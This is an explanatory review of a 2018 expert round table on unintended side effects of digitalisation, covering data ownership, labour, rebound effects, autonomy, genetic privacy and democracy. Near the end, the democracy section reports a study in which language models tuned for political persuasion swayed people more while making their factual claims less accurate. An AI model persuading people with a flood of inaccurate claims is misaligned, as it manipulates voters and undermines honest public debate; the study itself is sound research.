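# The 2018 European expert round table on unintended side effects of the digital transition (Scholz, Renn and others)

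## What was the round table, and how did it reach its findings?

The European expert round table on the digital transition met for one day in Bonn, Germany, in September 2017 to discuss the unintended side effects of digital technology. Seventeen experts, from fields as different as genetics, factory engineering and cyberwarfare, supplied short written statements. *Unintended Side Effects of the Digital Transition* (Scholz, Bartelsman and colleagues, 2018) presents the results and was published in the journal *Sustainability* on 13 June 2018. The paper is 48 pages long and has eighteen authors, fifteen of whom had supplied statements.

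Roland Scholz, the corresponding author, is a sustainability scientist at the Danube University Krems in Austria and an affiliate scholar of the Institute for Advanced Sustainability Studies (IASS) in Potsdam. Ortwin Renn was the scientific director of IASS. According to RIFS, the institute's successor, the two later led a German follow-up project together.

Scholz had launched a series of such meetings with two Krems colleagues, Peter Parycek and Gerald Steiner. They complained in the project description of the University for Continuing Education Krems (the university's present name) that much of the research money went into building the technology, while social research got comparatively little and covered only a few topics, such as privacy and lost jobs.

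The first meeting took place at the University of Tokyo on 19 February 2017. *Unintended Side Effects of Digital Transition* (Sugiyama, Deguchi, Ema and colleagues, 2017) reports on that meeting and defines the digital transition as the shift of economic, social and personal life onto digital data, algorithms and networks. The organisers chose "transition" over "revolution" or "transformation" because they hoped to learn from existing sustainability research on transitions, such as those in energy. They also chose not to discuss the technologies one at a time, because they thought the technologies affect society in combination.

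The group calls an unintended side effect an "unseen", and the term's meaning broadened between the two papers. In Tokyo the organisers started from unseens that could endanger systems that people value and that help society withstand shocks. In Bonn they asked for positive unseens as well as negative ones, though most of the European unseens are still harms. Mattias Höjer and Lorenz Hilty, who wrote on the environment, described a positive one in which digital services match people with unused rooms, so a city needs fewer buildings and uses energy and space more efficiently.

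### From invitation to main messages

Scholz and colleagues give the Bonn meeting three goals:

- to identify positive or negative unseens linked to the digital transition;
- to reflect on how science could study them in an overarching way;
- to project which of them might become subjects of transdisciplinary processes, meaning organised work in which scientists and practitioners jointly define and study a social problem.

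The third goal is to work toward "socially robust orientations", meaning guidance that rests on sound science and that affected groups can understand and accept.

The organisers divided the subject into ten perspectives and assigned one or two experts to each. This produced 42 propositions, three to five per perspective, each a short statement about a change and its possible side effects.

| Perspective | Experts (country) | Propositions |
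|---|---|---|
| Industrial change | Schuh, Prote (Germany) | 4 |
| Economic change | Bartelsman (Netherlands) | 4 |
| Environmental systems | Höjer (Sweden), Hilty (Switzerland) | 4 |
| Social and neuropsychology | Diefenbach, Montag (Germany) | 5 |
| Genetics | Franke (Netherlands) | 3 |
| Big data analytics | Parycek, Viale Pereira (Austria) | 4 |
| Cybersecurity and warfare | Hill (Switzerland/Britain) | 5 |
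| Ethics and the digital | Kirchner, Dowek (France) | 5 |
| Global social change | Helbing, Klauser (Switzerland) | 4 |
| Sustainable development | Grunwald, Renn (Germany) | 4 |

Armin Grunwald and Renn wrote about efficiency gains offset by rising consumption, about digital threats to democracy, about the loss and redefinition of labour, and about transdisciplinary work as a way to manage the transition.

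At the meeting, the participants worked from the propositions and spent a full day looking for what the unseens had in common and how they were related. The record includes a set of "living pinboards", which gathered topics for further work. Two topics have the most entries, with four each. One is the role of data in the economy, including who owns data and what it is worth. The other covers ethical questions about human autonomy and the redefinition of humanity. The future of cities and regions has two entries. Ten more items are listed without a count, among them "Who decides on facts and truth" and the power of algorithms.

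A set of main messages followed directly after the meeting. The best known, as Scholz and colleagues summarise it, is that the "ownership, economic value, use and access of data", together with algorithmic decision-making, call for a transdisciplinary process. The German project DiDaT later took this message as its starting point, according to the project's newsletter (IASS, 2020). The pinboard counts alone don't explain why data received more attention than the ethical questions, which had just as many entries.

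The last step was a cluster-based content analysis of the propositions and the discussion. Cluster analysis sorts items into groups whose members resemble each other more than they resemble the rest. For their methods, Scholz and colleagues cite a textbook on the technique, a handbook for the statistics program SPSS, and the anthropologist Clifford Geertz's essay on "thick description", which means interpreting what people do in its full context. So they probably grouped the material partly by computer and partly by reading it themselves. The reading matters a great deal with only a few dozen short texts, because someone has to decide what each text is about before a program can compare it with the others.

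Scholz and colleagues drew the paper's broadest claim from these clusters and their own theory of how digital technology changes society. They claim that the digital transition "calls for redefining economy, labor, democracy, and humanity". This claim is less directly supported by the evidence than the message about data. They present the data message as a suggestion by the experts, and the four redefinitions as a larger picture that emerged from the analysis.

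### How the paper classifies an unseen

An appendix to the paper condenses the European propositions into 34 rows. Each row has a label and four further entries: the system affected, the technology, the change people wanted from it, and the side effect. Take the row on genetic discrimination, from a proposition by Lude Franke, a geneticist in Groningen:

- **System affected:** the human right of privacy.
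- **Technology:** reading the genetic code at low cost.
- **Intended change:** access to information about diseases.
- **Side effect:** DNA information is easy to get, for about 30 US dollars, and can enter into decisions about health insurance, jobs and education.

The scheme works well here because it links the harm to the same cheap sequencing that brings the benefit, and it gives researchers a specific question to investigate, which is whether insurers actually use such data.

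Other rows fit the table's categories less well. The row on a digital-war convention, from a proposition by the consultant Richard Hill, lists destruction by cybercriminals as the "intended change" and a Geneva Digital Convention, which is a remedy, as the side effect. Hill's row on mass surveillance lists greater economic and political power over the individual as the intended change and loss of privacy as the side effect, but anyone who wanted that power would almost certainly have expected the loss of privacy. Whether an effect is "unintended" depends on whose intentions are meant, and the table has no column for this.

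Scholz and colleagues also classify unseens by the size of the system affected, using six levels: the individual, the group, the organisation (mainly companies), the institution (government bodies), the society (nation states) and the human species. For genetic and medical unseens, the appendix also covers organs and cells. Some unseens span several levels, and they place cyberwar on all of them, from single people up to networks of countries.

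They also sort the questions that data raises by what happens to the data: storage, retrieval, processing or transmission. For storage, they ask who hosts whose data, where and with what technology. For retrieval, they ask who gets access, under what constraints and with what search algorithms. For processing, they ask who processes the data, for what purpose, and which systems the result affects. This scheme is plainer than the others and probably easier to use, because each question has an answer that someone could find.

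### What the method can and cannot support

The panel was small, with seventeen people, and regionally narrow. Twelve worked in Germany, Switzerland or Austria, and nobody came from southern or eastern Europe. The choice of perspectives matters even more than the number of people. The paper includes unintended side effects related to genetics because the organisers invited a geneticist. Law has no perspective of its own, although data ownership became the main message. For the same reason, the number of propositions on a subject does not show how important it is. Cyberwarfare has five and the economy four because of how the organisers and experts divided the work.

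The panel deliberately had no lay members. According to the University for Continuing Education Krems, the 2017 round tables kept to the perspective of science so that they could first find a structure connecting technical questions with social ones. Practitioners were to come in later. That order is sensible, but it has a drawback at the first step. Atsuo Kishimoto, who wrote on risk management for the Tokyo meeting, pointed out that different groups see different threats. Deciding what needs protecting (privacy, say, or freedom of choice) therefore requires asking citizens and stakeholders as well as experts.

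Kishimoto's second point, the most damaging for the European list, was that risk combines likelihood and severity, and that people who write about threats often leave out likelihood. Kishimoto proposed that researchers specify what they want to protect and how to measure it, then estimate, at least roughly, how likely and how severe each threat is. Scholz and colleagues reproduce the Tokyo unseens in an appendix table, which includes Kishimoto's list of things to protect but not the proposal to estimate likelihood. Their table of European unseens has no column for likelihood or severity. Readers can learn from it that digital efficiency gains may raise energy use and that autonomous weapons may fire on the wrong people, but not which risk should take priority.

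The list fails as a ranking of dangers because it has no probabilities and the panel was not representative. It can still serve as a research agenda, since a topic may deserve study before anyone knows how likely the danger is. Sugiyama and colleagues had good reason to want such an agenda, because public debate in 2017 gave disproportionate attention to unemployment, privacy and superintelligent machines. They acknowledged that their own meeting included few experts from few disciplines, and asked readers to take the results "only as indicative". The same caution applies to the European panel, though it was more than twice as large.

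The round table differed from a Delphi survey, an older way of collecting expert judgement on which Scholz and colleagues cite two methodological works. In a typical Delphi survey, experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers, and then answer again, often several times. Anonymity keeps well-known experts from swaying the others, and the repeated rounds show whether opinions converge. The round table instead published its propositions under their writers' names and held a single day of discussion. This let the experts state problems in their own words and question each other directly, which helps when nobody yet knows the right questions. The Tokyo organisers had come a little closer to Delphi by having each participant write three propositions after the discussion, with up to 150 words of comment on each, a step Sugiyama and colleagues call "Delphi-like".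 In Bonn the experts wrote their propositions before the discussion, so the propositions reflect what they brought to the meeting more than what they learned there.

Most of the experts who supplied the propositions also co-wrote the analysis. The paper appeared in a special issue of *Sustainability* guest-edited by three of its co-authors, Scholz, Parycek and Steiner. Four anonymous reviewers read it, and one is credited with an idea in the discussion. Reviewers can catch weak arguments, but they can't easily tell whether a different analyst would have sorted the propositions into the same clusters.

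### Other panels, other findings

The best available check on the method is to compare the findings of panels with different members. The Tokyo panel had seven members, six from Japanese institutions plus Scholz. Some of the unintended side effects it identified also came up in Bonn, such as the power of platform companies and the loss of jobs to AI. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the organisers used the Tokyo propositions as input to the European meeting and Scholz took part in both.

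Arisa Ema, in Tokyo, raised two concerns that don't have their own rows among the European unseens. One was about "want-nots", people who choose to live without a technology and lose out once everyone else has it. The other was that AI built by a few American companies would suit Westerners and put others at a disadvantage.

Sugiyama and colleagues attribute such differences largely to culture. They write that Japanese experts think more about how to live alongside robots and less about a machine intelligence that outcompetes humankind, a worry they regard as more typical of North America and Europe. The two lists don't support this, though the panels were so small that one guest's concerns could outweigh a national tendency. None of the 34 European rows is about superintelligence, and the only row about it in either list comes from Tokyo, where Junichiro Mori feared that a few firms' hold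 on data and talent could lead to a single dominant superintelligence.

A third round table was held in Curitiba, Brazil, on 9 and 10 August 2018, according to its workbook. The resulting paper, *South American Expert Roundtable* (2020), has eleven sets of propositions. It again covers industrial change, economic change and digital democracy, but replaces genetics, neuropsychology and warfare with corruption, cybercrime, occupational health, smart cities, and banking and cryptocurrency. The European meeting had led to a project on the use of data. After the South American meeting, Edimara Luciano, who had written the propositions on corruption, outlined a project with Scholz on reducing corruption in Brazil.

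## What side effects did it find in data and the economy?

Economists usually explain how much a country or company can produce by its capital (such as machines and buildings), labour and natural resources. In *Unintended Side Effects of the Digital Transition*, Scholz and colleagues write that knowledge and data now supplement these three as "major economic variables". They add that digital data and technologies lead to a "post-fuel industry (post-) capitalism", a phrase too vague to test. The claim that data have become an input to production is more useful. It came from Eric Bartelsman, the Dutch economist on the panel. In *From New Technology to Productivity*, written for the European Commission, Bartelsman (2019) later argued that digital technologies could change the framework economists need for analysing the supply side of the economy.

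Data behave differently from the older inputs. A tonne of steel in one factory isn't available to another, but any number of companies can use the same data at once, and a copy costs almost nothing. For steel, the owner normally decides who uses it, and the market price shows roughly what it is worth. For data, these things come apart:

- **Ownership:** A farmer can own a tractor while the only record of what it measured is on the manufacturer's server.
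- **Value:** Data may be worth little until someone combines them with other data. A buyer also can't judge them properly without seeing them, and by then the buyer may no longer need to pay.
- **Use:** The same driving records can help a city plan its roads or help an insurer raise someone's premium.
- **Access:** A company with the only copy can shut out its competitors, even though sharing the data would use nothing up.

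### Bartelsman's four propositions

Bartelsman's first proposition, on the knowledge economy, is about companies that try to profit from intangible assets, such as software, designs and data. Scholz and colleagues' table lists the side effects as a "dispersion of productivity and profitability", meaning a wider gap between the best companies and the rest, and a change in the nature of products. One reason to expect a wider gap is that good software is expensive to write but cheap to copy, so a company that has it can grow quickly without its costs rising as fast. Researchers could test this by ranking the companies in each industry by output per worker and checking whether the gap grows fastest in industries where companies rely most on data.

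The second proposition, on digitalised labour, is that software will take over routine manual and analytic work, while new supply chains will require different skills. Researchers can test this too, because they can classify jobs by how routine they are and count the people who do them.

The table row for the third proposition, "Income Inequality", lists a "productivity paradox", skewed data, falling profits from tangible knowledge and new types of growth from intangible capital. It doesn't mention wages or who would become poorer. The productivity paradox is an old puzzle in economics. Companies bought computers in large numbers, but for years the productivity statistics hardly improved. Intangible capital could plausibly increase inequality, since the income from it goes to its owners, who may be few. The table leaves out that step, so the proposition as worded contains no testable claim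 about inequality.

### Who created the value?

The fourth proposition is about property rights. Bartelsman was concerned that it is becoming unclear who generated a new and profitable idea, and that goods produced with transactional data (the records left when people buy or use things) may lead to monopolies. Scholz and colleagues explain that a self-learning machine and the provider of the data both contribute to the new knowledge. They conclude that avoiding an economic imbalance requires new forms of property rights, and their table mentions patents and copyright.

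An invented example shows why the question is hard. An engineering company sells a milling machine to a factory that makes car parts. The machine records its vibration and temperature, and the engineering company's software learns from these records to predict when a cutting tool will break. The predictions save the factory 100,000 euros a year. The engineering company then sells the improved software to the factory's competitors.

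The software would have had nothing to learn from without the factory's records, and those records would have been useless without the engineering company's sensors and software. If each company claims whatever would be lost without its contribution, each claims the full 100,000 euros, and the claims add up to twice the value that exists. The machine can't collect a share, so in practice the value it contributes goes to whoever owns the software.

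When fifty factories supply data, removing one factory's records would barely worsen the predictions, so each factory seems to contribute almost nothing, even though the software couldn't exist without their combined data. An engineering company that negotiates with them one at a time can therefore offer each very little. This is probably the most practical form of the imbalance, and it doesn't require anyone to break a contract or steal data.

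### Platforms and the "data governors"

The production engineers Günther Schuh and Jan-Philipp Prote wrote about Industrie 4.0, the German name for manufacturing in which machines, products and companies exchange data over networks. Companies want it because it makes production leaner. The side effect Schuh and Prote named is a "misallocation of profits to 'data governors'" in business across industries.

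Their proposition on platform economics extends this concern. A platform is a digital service that connects buyers with sellers, or machines with the companies that maintain them, and sets the terms of their dealings. The intended change was to strengthen industry. According to the table, the side effect is that the platform economy "abandons traditional industry" and creates new winners and losers. This could happen to the car-parts factory. A platform with data on the prices and spare capacity of every such factory could send each order to the cheapest one and charge a fee, while the factories become interchangeable.

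Hiroshi Deguchi had described a similar problem in consumer markets at the Tokyo round table. He expected platform providers to build oligopolies, markets that a few companies dominate. He also expected web-based job markets to lower the incomes and social security of the freelancers who depend on them.

These claims are harder to test than Bartelsman's first two. "New winners and losers" fits almost any outcome. Testing for "misallocation" would require a standard for the correct allocation, including how much a platform deserves for a service its customers find useful. A testable version would be that platform operators take a growing share of the profits in a particular industry, such as machine building.

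The German machine builders' association, VDMA, says platform-based products have long been established in mechanical and plant engineering, but the revenues to cover their costs have been lower than hoped. This is evidence against the expectation that platforms would strengthen industry. It doesn't confirm that data governors took the profits, because nobody may have earned much from industrial platforms yet.

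### What happens to work

Three sets of experts stressed different effects on labour. Bartelsman expected machines to replace people in routine jobs. Schuh and Prote expected white-collar workers to need new qualifications across several disciplines, and blue-collar workers to gain new possibilities. Armin Grunwald and Ortwin Renn called their proposition "Loss of and redefining Labor". Its entries in the table are the end of boring routine work, a change in the demand for labour, and a "reduction of time in many domains of labor". The table does not show whether less time means a shorter working week or fewer jobs.

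Scholz and colleagues combine these propositions to argue that work will require higher knowledge, which will create a new digital divide and may bring the loss of what people traditionally think of as labour. They also write that AI-based machines "may take over major domains of human labor", but they give no date, occupation or number, so the claim can't be proved wrong.

The narrower claims can be compared with what has happened since. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) analysed records from the American payroll company ADP, covering between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month. They found no widespread job losses through June 2026. Employment in their sample had grown by about 6% since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

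Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three fifths. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown at the same pace as in the others. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. The shortfall came mainly from companies hiring fewer young people, and less from people leaving or losing their jobs. It was concentrated in occupations where people use AI mostly to replace human tasks.

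There is still disagreement about how much of this AI caused. According to Fortune (2026), Google economists blamed interest rates, and other critics blamed overhiring in the technology sector or distortions from remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked and remains when they exclude technology companies. They still describe their findings as descriptive. Some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, the gap shrinks when they account for education, and it is larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. AI probably caused part of the gap, but the payroll records aren't enough to determine how much.

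Danish evidence points to a smaller effect. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) linked surveys of AI use among 25,000 workers in 11 highly exposed occupations to official records of earnings and hours through December 2024. They used difference-in-differences, which compares how an outcome changed over time in one group with how it changed in a less affected group. They found no effect on earnings or hours and could rule out any effect larger than 2%. Employers had reorganised tasks instead, and many workers had taken on new ones related to AI.

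The two studies are easier to reconcile than they appear. The Danish records end eighteen months before the American ones, which is a long time for a technology improving this quickly. Data on the pay and hours of employed people also reveal little about graduates who were never hired, although the Danish estimates for whole workplaces should capture some of that missing hiring.

The results for the 2017 propositions are mixed. The Danish study tests Grunwald and Renn's "reduction of time" fairly directly, and generative AI didn't reduce recorded hours in its first two years. Bartelsman's claim about routine analytic work fits the American pattern better. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI may be automating the checkable, process-heavy tasks that used to justify hiring beginners, while making experienced staff more productive. As worded in the table, the propositions on labour don't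 distinguish beginners from experienced workers. That distinction matters for Grunwald and Renn's hope of escaping boring routine work, because many people learn a profession by doing routine work.

### Rebound effects

Two pairs of experts on the panel independently raised the rebound effect, in which rising use or consumption cancels part or all of an efficiency saving. Mattias Höjer and Lorenz Hilty expected digital efficiency to make products cheaper, so that people would buy more of them and producers would need more energy and materials. They expected this to happen if production doesn't "dematerialise", or do without the physical materials. Grunwald and Renn also expected energy and material use to rise, because of lower costs and a growing economy.

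As a hypothetical example, suppose people use a digital service 100 times and each use takes one unit of energy, for a total of 100 units. If a better version needs 20% less energy per use and nothing else changes, the total falls by 20 units to 80.

| Change in use | Total energy | Share of the saving lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 0% |
| 10% more | 88 | 40% |
| 25% more | 100 | 100% |
| 40% more | 112 | 160% |

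With 10% more use, the total is 110 times 0.8, or 88 units. The service saves 12 units instead of 20, so 40% of the saving is lost. With 25% more use, all of it is lost. Beyond that point, the more efficient service uses more energy than the old one, which researchers call backfire. In general, if *s* is the saving per use and *g* is the growth in use, both as fractions, the share of the saving lost is *g*(1 − *s*)/*s*.

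The calculation is valid only for growth in use that the efficiency gain caused. If use would have risen by 10% anyway, for example because the population was growing, the total would still be 88 but there would be no rebound. Grunwald and Renn's wording is loose on this point, since a growing economy uses more energy for many reasons. Scholz and colleagues use the term even more loosely. Their table applies "rebound effects" to unclear roles and misread public demands in digital policymaking, which involve no efficiency saving.

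The most thorough recent review of the subject is *Rebound-Effekte durch digitale Leistungen und Produkte* (2026), a study by Behrendt, Henseling and colleagues for the German Environment Agency. They reviewed the literature on 28 examples of digitalisation, from e-books to data centres. Hilty is a co-author, so the study isn't a fully independent check on the 2017 proposition. The team chose examples in which researchers had already demonstrated or suspected rebounds, so the study can't show how common rebounds are.

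It is much better at explaining how rebound effects arise. Behrendt and colleagues describe four mechanisms: price, convenience, saved time and additional products. Smart heating uses less energy per unit, but its convenience may lead people to heat their rooms for longer. Saved time can also increase consumption, because people who work from home can spend their former commuting hours on other activities, some of which use a lot of energy. This complicates another of Höjer and Hilty's propositions, that home offices in rural areas reduce daily travel. Material rebounds occur when efficient technology leads to additional products. Many e-book readers, for instance, still buy printed books.

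Behrendt and colleagues conclude that digital products are likely to cause rebounds, but that no reliable data exist for estimating their size. The literature mostly describes plausible mechanisms and contains few measurements. The best-known figure comes from the Global e-Sustainability Initiative, an association of large IT companies, which estimated in 2015 that rebounds would cancel only about 11% of the emissions that digital technology could save. Behrendt and colleagues consider the assumptions opaque and very optimistic. In the illustration above, an 11% rebound would mean that a 20% cut in energy per use led people to use the service less than 3% more.

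The round table's claim about rebounds has the clearest test of its economic claims, because it predicts a quantity that researchers can measure. However, it is difficult to work out what people would have done without the efficiency gain. Behrendt and colleagues cite one study that got closer to this by looking at how people behave on second-hand platforms. It found that one group of users, the "reducers", saved resources, while another, the "accelerators", did not. The size of the rebound on such a platform therefore depends on who uses it, which a single percentage for all digital technology would hide.

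## What side effects did it find for human autonomy and democracy?

On the pinboards in Bonn, participants grouped their ethical concerns around "human autonomy vs. autonomous technology". One entry was "externalization of control", which presumably means that something outside a person starts to control decisions the person used to make. The propositions in *Unintended Side Effects of the Digital Transition* describe three different ways this can happen, which the pinboard phrase does not distinguish.

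Digital systems can limit a delivery driver's autonomy in several ways. Dispatch software may assign the route, or an app may let the driver choose from only three routes. Even a driver who is free to take any road may avoid the street with the trade union's office because the employer can see where the van is. Fixing one of these problems can leave the other two unchanged.

### Deciding, choosing and being watched

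Christian Montag and Sarah Diefenbach, the panel's psychologists, wrote about decisions that people hand to software. Their "Human robot" proposition concerns AI-based robots and decision aids, which people want because they hope for more rational decisions. The table lists as side effects that a machine's decisions have more impact than a human's and that liability is unresolved.

The impact is plausibly greater because a program that misreads a certain kind of scan can affect patients in every hospital that uses it, while a doctor who makes the same mistake affects only their own patients. If a patient is harmed, the doctor, the hospital and the developer can each blame the others. If the program has kept learning since the hospital bought it, the developer can also say that the faulty version isn't the one it sold. Lawyers have not agreed on who should be liable. Beckers and Teubner (2023),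 in *Responsibility for Algorithmic Misconduct*, reject both a single liability rule for all algorithms and separate rules for each sector. They want liability to depend on the type of machine behaviour.

Peter Parycek and Gabriela Viale Pereira saw a similar risk in government. Automated decisions could serve the public interest better, but officials could also misread what people want and drift toward technocracy, adopting solutions that ignore the local context.

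People lose autonomy when they hand a decision to software and overruling it becomes hard, either because nobody can tell how the software reached its answer or because people have forgotten how to decide without it. Someone who lets software pick a train connection saves time without losing autonomy, because they can still overrule it.

People can also make their own choices while someone else selects the information they rely on. Armin Grunwald and Ortwin Renn feared "selective, personally biased, opinionated information". Their row in the table refers to the "reality shift" that Hiroshi Deguchi had described in Tokyo, in which each person receives a constructed picture of the world and no longer gets the feedback that would correct it. For example, a voter who sees only stories about crime may sincerely choose the candidate who is toughest on crime, and whoever selected the stories has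 then strongly influenced the vote without interfering with it directly.

Richard Hill's proposition on mass surveillance lists the loss of "freedom of thought by search engines" among its side effects. People can lose this freedom without any interference, because they often form opinions by looking things up and may not make a search if they expect an employer or the police to see it. Researchers can test this by checking whether searches on sensitive subjects fall after news about surveillance. Hill's entry also includes hidden, undetectable censorship. Searchers don't know which results are missing, so this is really a case of selected information and is much harder to study.

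### Genetic privacy

Lude Franke's worry about the use of DNA data in insurance, jobs and education was reasonable. People can't leave their DNA at home as they can a phone, and *Genetic Data Governance in Crisis* (2025) lists recent proposals to use genetic data for insurance premiums, educational outcomes and proxies for intelligence. But these proposals don't show how often anyone has lost a job or an insurance policy over a DNA test.

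The only American federal law on the subject, the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008, covers two of Franke's three areas, employment and health insurance, but not education. Canada passed a law in 2017 that relies on consent. It bars anyone from requiring a genetic test or its results, and an insurer needs the client's written permission to collect the results.

Consent works less well for DNA than for most personal data, because relatives share so much of it. A woman who gives an insurer her genetic test results may also reveal something about her brother's risk of disease without his consent. Sugiyama and colleagues had concluded from the Tokyo discussion that genetic knowledge calls for a new definition of privacy, and the effect on relatives is probably the best argument for one.

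### Fragmented days and "digital depression"

Montag and Diefenbach (2018) explained the reasoning behind their propositions at much greater length in *Towards Homo Digitalis*. Their argument about fragmented daily life starts from "flow", the psychologist Mihály Csíkszentmihályi's term for complete absorption in a task. Flow depends on a task that matches the person's skill and on concentration, which incoming messages break. Montag and Diefenbach expect moderate smartphone use to raise productivity and heavier use to lower it, but the turning point is "still to be defined", so almost any result would fit the theory.

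Diefenbach uses the term "digital depression" mainly as a metaphor, rather than a diagnosis, for habits that gradually make people less happy and that, on reflection, nobody wanted. In a survey that Montag and Diefenbach cite, 87% of respondents said that other people's phone use at least sometimes hurt the conversation or the atmosphere, but only 11% saw their own use in company as a problem. This is one of the clearest unintended side effects in the collection, because each person adds a little to a result that almost everyone dislikes.

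The table also lists "limited emotional feedback by digital vaulting" as a cause. Sugiyama and colleagues use "digital vaulting", or "digital curtain", to describe people's contact with the world becoming less direct as digital media surround them. For example, someone who cancels dinner with one line in a group chat, rather than by phoning each friend, doesn't have to explain or hear the disappointment that might have persuaded them to come after all.

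### Brains and hormones

The propositions also cover effects on the brain, hormones and epigenetics (chemical changes that switch genes on or off without altering the DNA). The evidence available in early 2018 varied widely, as Montag and Diefenbach mostly acknowledge.

| Claim | Evidence they cite | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Interruptions break concentration | Disruptions as short as 2.8 seconds derailed people's train of thought | The cost over months of real work |
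| Touchscreens change how the brain handles touch | Electrical recordings showed that the brain's response to the thumb varied with daily phone use | Any sign of harm |
| Gaming changes brain structure | Grey matter shrank in one region after six weeks of an online role-playing game | Whether the change lasts or matters in daily life |
| Heavy Facebook use goes with a smaller reward region | Researchers compared brain scans with phone logs | Which of the two causes the other |
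| Digital life alters hormones or gene activity | Only candidate genes to examine | A study that measured the effect |

A change in the brain is not in itself damage. London taxi drivers who memorise the city's streets develop a larger hippocampus, which people use for navigation, and Montag and Diefenbach remark that reading their article will slightly change the reader's brain. The touchscreen result is no more alarming than the finding that violinists' brains represent their fingers in an unusual way.

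The hormonal claim rests on analogy. Human touch affects oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding, so replacing touch with messages might affect it too, but an experiment on hugging can't establish what a text message does. In Tokyo, Roland Scholz wrote that epigenetic effects of intense exposure to 3D visuals "cannot be discounted". In the European abstract, Scholz and colleagues state without any such caution that exposure to digital, fragmented data affects "psycho-neuro-endocrinological processes". Almost any experience affects the nervous system, but the effect on hormones was still a conjecture.

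Later experiments give better support to the claims about attention and well-being. *Blocking Mobile Internet on Smartphones Improves Sustained Attention, Mental Health, and Subjective Well-Being* (Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial with 467 participants. An app blocked the internet on their phones for two weeks, while calls, texts and the internet on their computers still worked. Participants sustained attention better on a test and reported better mental health and well-being. They also spent more time exercising and meeting people in person, which explains part of the gain. But they knew when the block was on, so their expectations may have influenced what they reported.

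Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) found much smaller effects in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*. They studied about 35,000 users before the 2020 American election and paid some of them to stay off one platform for six weeks. Compared with users who stayed off for only one week, those who left Facebook improved by 0.06 standard deviations on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety, and those who left Instagram improved by 0.04. An improvement of 0.06 would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd.

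The two results are compatible, because someone who gives up Facebook can open another app, while someone without mobile internet loses most of the interruptions at once. That fits Montag and Diefenbach's proposition on fragmentation, which concerns the constant stream of messages rather than any one service. The small average effect that Allcott and colleagues found gives little support for "digital depression" in the clinical sense, although a minority could suffer much more than the average.

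### Democracy: the same hope and the same fear

Grunwald and Renn hoped that web software would keep citizens better informed and so help them act democratically. They listed political manipulation, personally biased information, loss of privacy and "omnipresent surveillance" as side effects. Dirk Helbing and Stefan Klauser, who wrote on global social change, were more hopeful. They proposed "MOODs", or massive open online deliberations, in which large numbers of citizens could debate a question fairly and without censorship.

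The two pairs disagree less than this suggests. Helbing and Klauser's own row lists filter bubbles and censorship as side effects, along with the objection that the web is "a private good" and therefore no democratic tool. This probably means that companies own the places where people debate, since the web doesn't quite fit the economic definition of a private good, as one person's visit to a website rarely prevents another's. A company that earns money from attention has reason to promote whatever keeps people reading, which may not include a careful exchange about pension reform. So whether online deliberation works probably depends less on the software than on who runs it and how they pay for it.

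*Digitalisation and Democracy* (2021), a statement by Leopoldina, the German national academy of sciences, reports that digital media gave the public easier access to information and more ways to take part in politics, but also brought more misinformation, hate speech and attempts at manipulation. This supports both pairs in a general way, but the statement doesn't say which effect is larger. Scholz and colleagues' claim that digital technologies can alter democratic processes "intentionally or unintentionally" is even vaguer, and no observation could contradict it.

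Manipulation is easier to test, and conversational AI has made testing it more urgent. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 language models, then measured how far the participants' opinions moved. Additional training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. Tailoring arguments to the individual made less difference. The most effective methods worked by filling the conversation with factual claims, and where they increased persuasion, they also made the claims less accurate.

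This supports Grunwald and Renn on manipulation, but the mechanism differs from the one that "personally biased" information suggests. A model can persuade voters without much information about them. It can give everyone the same stream of claims, some of them false, faster than anyone can check them.

The experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues does not settle two of the experts' worries. It did not test filter bubbles, because tailoring an argument to a person is different from selecting the news that person sees over several years. Its participants had also agreed to talk to a model about politics, whereas a campaign has to find people willing to do so. The results show how persuasive a conversation can be once it starts, which is only one important part of the threat.

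### What would it mean to redefine humanity?

The claim that the digital transition calls for "redefining" humanity is older than the Bonn meeting. In Tokyo, Junichiro Mori wrote that AI might change people's emotions, faith and behaviour, and that it was time to revisit the concept of humanity. Sugiyama and colleagues made this a key statement of the Tokyo meeting and connected it to new moral and legal rules for how people relate to intelligent machines.

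Scholz and colleagues argue that digital exposure affects an individual's behaviour, thought and hormones, which changes families and groups, then culture, and finally "the essential quality and character of the human being". Researchers can test the early steps, and have done so for attention. They can also study whether families talk less when everyone has a phone at the table. They can't test the last step in the same way, because no measurement shows which qualities are essential, and being too distracted to finish a book doesn't stop a teenager from being human under any definition in use.

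The word "redefine" also covers two claims that need different evidence. One is that people are changing. The other is that they should change their concepts and laws, for instance on whether a machine can be responsible for a decision. The second claim could be right even if human psychology stayed the same, and it depends as much on argument as on experiment.

Scholz and colleagues also refer to "phylogenetic" development, meaning the evolution of the species. Phones and social media are weak examples of an effect on evolution, since children don't inherit changes to a parent's attention through DNA. Franke's proposition on the gene-editing tool CRISPR-Cas9 provides a far better example. Doctors could edit an embryo to prevent a disease, and the embryo's descendants could inherit the edit. Franke asked which diseases should be cured, at what stage of life and at what cost, and whether this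 would amount to a "directed evolution of a critical kind".

Researchers can at least find out what people accept in their relations with machines. A Japanese research group that included Arisa Ema asked policymakers, technologists, scholars and members of the public how intelligent machines should be used in areas such as child care, care for the elderly and the military. The groups gave markedly different answers, according to Sugiyama and colleagues, so anyone who wants to redefine humanity would first have to say whose definition they want to change.

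## What governance responses did it propose, and what became of them?

According to *Unintended Side Effects of the Digital Transition*, the experts at the Bonn round table made one joint proposal for action. They suggested transdisciplinary processes on data and algorithmic decision-making, which could lead to guidelines on the responsible use of data for the groups most concerned. The paper's eighteen authors also recommended a new research field on sustainable digital societies to find, analyse and manage vulnerabilities and unintended side effects ("unseens"). Individual experts made the more specific proposals, which didn't require the others' agreement.

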